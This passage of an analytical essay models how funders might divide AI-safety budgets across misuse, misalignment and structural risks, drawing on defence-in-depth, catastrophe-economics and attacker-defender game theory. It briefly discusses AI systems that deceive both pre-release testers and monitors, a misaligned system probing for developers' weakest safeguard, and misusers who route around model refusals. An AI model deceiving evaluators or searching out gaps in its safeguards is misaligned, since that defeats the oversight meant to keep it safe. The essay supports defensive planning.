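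The starting shares still matter because they determine what each party can get without a deal. If the misalignment party in the security example had 90 units and the misuse party had 10, the misalignment party could get 900 by acting alone, so it would reject a plan to put everything into security for 800. It would move at most 40 of its units to security in exchange for the other party's 10. Security would then get no more than 50 units, with the rest going to misalignment, compared with 100 units for security under an equal start.

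## What changes when risks are linked or attackers adapt?

Every budget so far has treated the categories as separate, so that the benefits of work in each can be added together. Adding them gives the wrong total when a disaster has to get past several safeguards, or when one disaster would leave nobody alive to suffer the next. It also gives the wrong total when one project reduces several risks, or when an attacker who finds one target protected moves on to another. Some of these links favour equal shares, and others count heavily against them.

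### Barriers that must all fail

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three barriers between humanity and extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive and rebuild even if it does. The chance that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience as well. Halving any one of these halves p, whatever the other two are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a funder could halve each chance, instead of how many percentage points she could take off it.

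Suppose each barrier's chance of failing falls as the same power of the money spent on it. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ spent on the three barriers, the chances are c₀x₁⁻ᵏ, g₀x₂⁻ᵏ and e₀x₃⁻ᵏ, where c₀, g₀ and e₀ are the chances after one unit of spending and k is a positive number. Multiplying them gives

p = c₀g₀e₀ × (x₁x₂x₃)⁻ᵏ

The starting levels only multiply the result by a constant, so the funder minimises p by making x₁x₂x₃ as large as possible. For a fixed total, a product is largest when its factors are equal (2 × 6 is 12, but 4 × 4 is 16). So an even split across the barriers is best, even if one is much more likely to fail than another.

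For example, let k be 1 and the starting chances 50%, 20% and 4%. If the funder puts 4 units into each barrier, the chances fall to 12.5%, 5% and 1%, and the chance of extinction is about 1 in 16,000. If she divides the same 12 units in proportion to the starting chances, so that the weakest barrier gets the most, extinction is nearly four times as likely.

The result holds only if the barriers respond to money in the same way. If their powers differ, the best shares are proportional to the powers, so powers of 1, 1 and 0.5 give shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. Returns must also diminish in relative terms. If each unit of money always removed the same percentage of a barrier's remaining chance of failure, all the money should go to the barrier with the highest percentage.

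Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three barriers (prevention, response and resilience), provided the budget is large enough to use up the best opportunities in one. They do not recommend equal shares. They make an exception for a large asteroid, where they would fund prevention and resilience but skip response, because any catastrophe it caused would almost certainly be global.

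They also leave open how to divide money between different risks. Their argument doesn't support an even split there, because work on misuse and work on misalignment aren't successive barriers against the same disaster. The argument is more useful within a single risk category. Someone using AI to start a pandemic might have to get a model to help, obtain genetic material from a supplier that screens its orders, and then outrun the public-health response. A funder could reasonably spend similar amounts on all three obstacles.

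Barriers can also fail together. Suppose tests before release and monitoring afterwards each miss 10% of dangerous AI systems. If they fail for unrelated reasons, 1% of the dangerous systems get past both. If half of the systems that deceive the testers also deceive the monitors, 5% get past both. An even split is still right as long as money improves monitoring at the same rate as before, because the starting levels don't affect the best split. But if the systems that deceive the testers would also defeat any improvement in monitoring, money spent on monitoring achieves less, so monitoring should get a smaller share.

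### Separate threats to survival

Equal shares are harder to justify when either of two threats would be enough to end humanity. Suppose one has a 50% chance of doing so and the other an independent 10% chance. The chance of escaping both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, so the total risk is 55%. Removing the first threat would lower the total risk to 10%, a reduction of 45 percentage points. Removing the second would lower it to 50%, a reduction of 5 points. Removing the first threat is therefore nine times as valuable, even though it is only five times as likely to end humanity.

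If two risks have probabilities p and q, removing the first raises the chance of survival by p(1 − q), and removing the second raises it by q(1 − p). The ratio of these gains is the ratio of the odds, p/(1 − p) to q/(1 − q). In the example, the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. Work on the smaller risk loses half its value because, half the time, the larger one would have killed everybody anyway.

If returns are logarithmic and the threats are equally tractable, their weights for small changes in spending are 83% and 17% based on size alone, but 90% and 10% once the link between them is included. The link also raises the waste from an even split from 22% to 31%, which strengthens the critic's case.

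The difference is large only because the probabilities are large. With risks of 3% and 0.6%, the larger is still five times the smaller, but removing it is worth only 5.1 times as much as removing the smaller. The correction is therefore negligible for anyone who accepts the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's figure of roughly 3% for extinction from AI, but it matters for someone who thinks misaligned AI is as likely as not to end humanity. It also applies only to harms that can happen just once, since one ruinous cyberattack doesn't prevent another.

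Removing both threats gains 55 points, which is more than the 45 and 5 points gained by removing each one alone. Once the large threat is gone, removing the small one is worth 10 points instead of 5. So a funder who expects other people to solve misalignment should value work on misuse more highly than they would at present levels of risk.

### Catastrophes that people survive

Survivors of one catastrophe can still suffer from another, which changes the calculation again. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a future date unless society pays to avert them. Each would halve consumption, the goods and services people live on. They assume that a given loss hurts people more the poorer they are.

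Society would then be willing to give up 40% of its consumption, now and at the later date, to avert one of the catastrophes. If there were no second catastrophe, it would give up only 33%. The danger of a second loss makes it more important to avoid the first, which is the opposite of what happens with extinction. But society would give up only 60% to avert both, less than the 80% you get by adding the figures for each one.

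If averting each of two catastrophes costs 35% and is worth 40%, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But society should avert only one, because after paying for the first, it would give up only 33% of what remained to avert the second, less than the 35% it would cost.

For any number of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck show that society should choose the set of projects that maximises

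(1 + the sum of the benefits) ÷ (the product of (1 + cost) over the projects)

where both benefits and costs are in terms of welfare. In one of their examples, the first project has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while the second and third each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The first project alone scores 1.33, the best of any single project. All three together score 1.37. But the second and third without the first score 1.41, so a government that starts with the best single project and then considers adding others will never reach the best set.

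They also apply the rule to rough figures for seven catastrophes. Averting bioterrorism is worth more than it costs at both levels of risk aversion they consider, but it belongs in the best set only at the lower level. At the higher level, averting a climate catastrophe replaces it. Their figures for both catastrophes are speculative, and they present the exercise as an illustration.

Spending doesn't necessarily become more even when society can reduce each risk partially. Under one natural assumption about costs, the best policy averts some catastrophes completely and ignores others. Unless there are ties, it partially reduces the risk of at most one.

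For AI safety grants, however, this problem is negligible. Martin and Pindyck show that the ordinary cost-benefit rule works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. The $1.85 billion that Manifund estimates for AI safety funders in 2026 is about 0.002% of world output. The problem would matter to a government considering halting AI development for several years, since that might cost enough to affect what the country could afford to do about other dangers.

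### One measure, several risks

Martin and Pindyck suggest treating nuclear and biological terrorism as one catastrophe, and adding their frequencies together, if the same policy would prevent both. A budget divided by category makes this difficult, because each team sees only part of what a shared measure achieves.

Suppose a foundation has 30 units of money and four possible projects costing 10 each. One would improve the security of AI companies' computers, which helps against both misuse and misalignment. Harm prevented is measured in invented units.

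| Project | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous requests | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Research on detecting deception | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Study of economic dependence on AI | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Computer security | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

If the foundation gives each category 10 units and each team funds the best project by its own standard, nobody funds computer security. The three chosen projects prevent 22 units of harm. Replacing the study of economic dependence with computer security would raise the total to 27, assuming the benefits don't overlap, but somebody has to add up each project's benefits across all the categories to find this out. Uneven budgets, including the critic's proportional split, have the same problem if the teams still judge projects separately.

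If the structural-risks team paid for computer security, the accounts would list a third of the money under structural risks, the smallest category, even though 10 of the 11 units of benefit would come from reducing misuse and misalignment.

Many organisations score their options for reducing risk and then fund them in order until the money runs out. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) argues that this fails to maximise the benefit when the options' effects are uncertain but correlated, because an option's score can't show how well it would combine with others. He recommends choosing the whole portfolio at once. His examples come from fields such as homeland security and computer security, but the same criticism applies to NIST's advice to rank AI risks for treatment.

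For example, a funder can afford two of three projects. The first is a filter that has a 50% chance of working and would prevent 20 units of harm if it did. The second is a similar filter that would work if and only if the first one did, and would stop 18 of the same 20 units. The third would prevent 6 units of a different harm. Their expected benefits are 10, 9 and 6, so ranking them this way would lead the funder to choose the two filters. But the second filter adds nothing to the first, so together they would prevent an average of only 10 units. The first filter and the third project would prevent an average of 16.

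Overlap like this matters to every funder, but correlation between projects that address different harms matters only to funders who are averse to risk. Whether those projects tend to succeed together doesn't change their average total benefit, just as the covariance of an investor's holdings doesn't change their average total return.

One risk can also cause others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend work on what they call risk factors, conditions such as bad global governance that weaken defences against many dangers without threatening extinction themselves. Competition between AI companies may be a risk factor. Suppose misalignment, misuse and structural risks have expected harms of 6, 3 and 1, and that removing the structural risks would also reduce the other two by a fifth. Removing them would then prevent 2.8 units of harm instead of 1. If all three categories are equally tractable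 and returns are logarithmic, their weights for small changes are about 51%, 25% and 24%, and an even split wastes 6% of the budget, compared with 18% without these links. Critics who call a category small should say whether they have counted the harm it causes through the others.

### When an attacker chooses the target

Terrorists may respond to one city's defences by attacking another, whereas strengthening buildings in one city doesn't make an earthquake elsewhere more likely. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) and *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) analyse this problem as a game in which the defender divides a budget among several targets and the attacker then chooses which to attack. In the simplest case, the two players want opposite things, unlike funders who wait for one another to pay.

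Suppose there are three targets with values of 6, 3 and 1. If the defender has spent x on a target worth v, an attack on it does damage of v × exp(−x). The defender has 2 units to spend, and the attacker will choose whichever target allows the most damage. If one defended target would suffer more damage than another, the defender can improve the worst outcome by moving money to it. At the best split, all the defended targets therefore have the same loss L:

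6 × exp(−x₁) = 3 × exp(−x₂) = L

This gives x₁ = ln(6/L) and x₂ = ln(3/L). Since the two must add up to 2, ln(18/L²) = 2, and L is about 1.56. The defender spends 1.35 on the large target and 0.65 on the middle one. The small target needs no protection, because attacking it would do damage of only 1. The last column of the table shows how much of the budget the defender could have left unspent without increasing the worst loss.

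| Split | Spending on the three targets | Damage if attacked | Worst loss | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.35, 0.65, 0 | 1.56, 1.56, 1.00 | 1.56 | 0% |
| Proportional | 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.81, 1.65, 0.82 | 1.81 | 15% |
| Concentrated | 2, 0, 0 | 0.81, 3.00, 1.00 | 3.00 | 65% |
| Even | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 3.08, 1.54, 0.51 | 3.08 | 67% |

The defence equalises losses across the three targets, not spending. Under the even split, the attacker chooses the large target, so the money spent on the other two does nothing. Spending everything on the large target is almost as bad, because the attacker then chooses the mid-sized one.

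If the target were random instead, with each equally likely, the best split would be the same, because with this damage formula the benefit of spending slightly more on a target is proportional to the remaining loss there. But the even split would waste only 28%, because money spent on any target would have some chance of being useful. The best splits differ if damage is v ÷ (1 + x). The defender should then spend 1.67 on the large target and 0.33 on the middle one against an attacker, but 1.34 and 0.66 if the target is random.

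A defender with a larger budget would spread it across more targets. The first 0.69 units should all go to the large target, which reduces the possible damage there to 3. The defender should then split further spending equally between the large and middle targets until the budget reaches 2.89, when the possible damage at each has fallen to 1. Any spending beyond that should be split equally among all three. With a budget of 10, the small target would get about 24%, so whether a small target should get money depends on how well the defender has already protected the others.

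### Attackers with their own aims

The example assumes that the attacker values the targets exactly as the defender does. When their values differ, protecting the wrong target can increase the damage. Suppose a successful cyberattack would do society 3 units of harm and a successful biological attack would do 6, but the attacker values them at 4 and 3. Both would succeed without any defence, so he chooses the cyberattack. If the defender halves the cyberattack's chance of success, its average value to him falls to 2, so he switches to the biological attack and society suffers 6 units of harm instead of the 3 it would have suffered with no defence. If the defender had lowered the chance only to just above 75%, the attacker would have stayed with the cyberattack, and the average harm would have been about 2.25.

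According to Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, a defender in a game of this kind should still make the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible, even when the two value the targets differently. The defender then evens out how attractive the targets are to the attacker, which may be quite different from the harm that attacks on them would do to society.

Usually the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. In *Choosing What to Protect*, an earlier summary of the model, Bier (2005) says that past models generally advised defenders to protect only one or a few targets, which she calls unrealistic. Nobody would spend the whole US security budget on smallpox, however deadly an attack might be, because terrorists may have no access to the virus or may fear infecting their own communities. In her model, which allows for this uncertainty, the defender should spread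 the money further if an attack on another target is likely enough, but it can still be best to leave a low-value target undefended.

In the earlier example, the defender should move some money to the small target if there is more than about a 44% chance that the attacker has only enough skill to attack that one. Below that, the small target should still get nothing, even though the defender knows that someone might attack it.

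Bier also describes a real budget close to the one critics object to. A US formula for terrorism preparedness grants guaranteed every state 0.75% of the money, so 40% of the total was split equally, regardless of size, risk or need. An official in a rural county in Washington state complained, "We're getting stuff we won't use." A programme meant to correct this by funding the largest and most endangered cities grew from seven cities to 80 in about a year. One political defence of such spending is that small states may not vote for urgent projects unless they also receive something. But Bier quotes a critic who found the minimum larger than in most federal grant programmes, which suggests that a smaller one would have been enough to win their votes.

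In the model, a defender with enough equally attractive targets does best to protect none of them. As the number of targets grows, the chance that the attacker will choose any particular one approaches zero, while the cost of protecting it stays the same. Bier suggests trying to make attacks less worthwhile for the attacker instead, for example by threatening retaliation.

A measure that protects every target at once avoids this difficulty. Powell's 2007 model includes border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all targets when they succeed. In the worked example, once two targets need protection, an extra unit has to be divided between them. A shared measure is then a better use of money if it is more than half as effective per unit as protecting a single target. With ten targets, it would only need to be more than a tenth as effective.

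### How well this describes AI misuse

Some attackers who use AI fit the model well. Anyone can try a publicly available chatbot, so an attacker can learn which requests it refuses and look for another method. If one company's model is well guarded, he can try another company's, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's filters. Money spent making one model refuse dangerous requests may prevent less harm than it appears to, because some of the people refused will succeed elsewhere.

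Bier and colleagues find that a single defender does better than several who act separately. Each of the several gains by pushing the attacker towards the others, so together they spend too much. This finding fits AI companies poorly because it assumes that whoever controls a target suffers the loss if an attack succeeds, and most victims of AI misuse would be outside the company that built the model. A company may therefore spend too little, although its spending can also push attackers elsewhere. Bier notes that spending can be too low in computer security as well, since protecting one computer also helps keep a virus from reaching others.

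The model assumes a single attacker who sees the defences perfectly and picks the best target. Real criminals vary in skill and purpose. A fraudster whose methods stop working is unlikely to start designing viruses, and a novice may be able to follow only one set of instructions. If most attackers are committed to one kind of attack, the funder's problem is closer to the version in which the target is random, and the even split is less wasteful.

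Some defences are also hidden from attackers. In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender prefers to make her allocation public so that the attacker will respond to it, but the attacker can't learn anything about the targets' values from where the money goes. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows more than the attacker about which sites are weak. Extra spending on a weak site helps protect it but may also reveal that it is weak. An AI company might therefore announce that it screens requests about biological weapons without revealing which ones still get through.

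The other risk categories mostly fall outside the model, because mistakes and structural risks involve no attacker looking for unprotected targets. Some defences work against dangers both with and without an attacker. Powell gives the example of public health, where bioterrorism and natural outbreaks threaten the same people. A funder who valued disease surveillance only as a defence against AI-assisted terrorists would give it too little. A misaligned AI system is an intermediate case. Developers would have to defend against a system that searched for their weakest safeguard much as they would against a human attacker, but a system that had only picked up a bad habit in training would not adapt to their defences in this way.

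For misuse, at least, a funder should be careful about judging a threat by how often it has occurred. Attackers may have ignored a method only because an easier one was available. In the worked example, nobody would attack the small target until the defender had spent 2.89 units protecting the other two. A record of past attacks would show no danger to the small target, but beyond that point, spending more on only the other two would be wasted.
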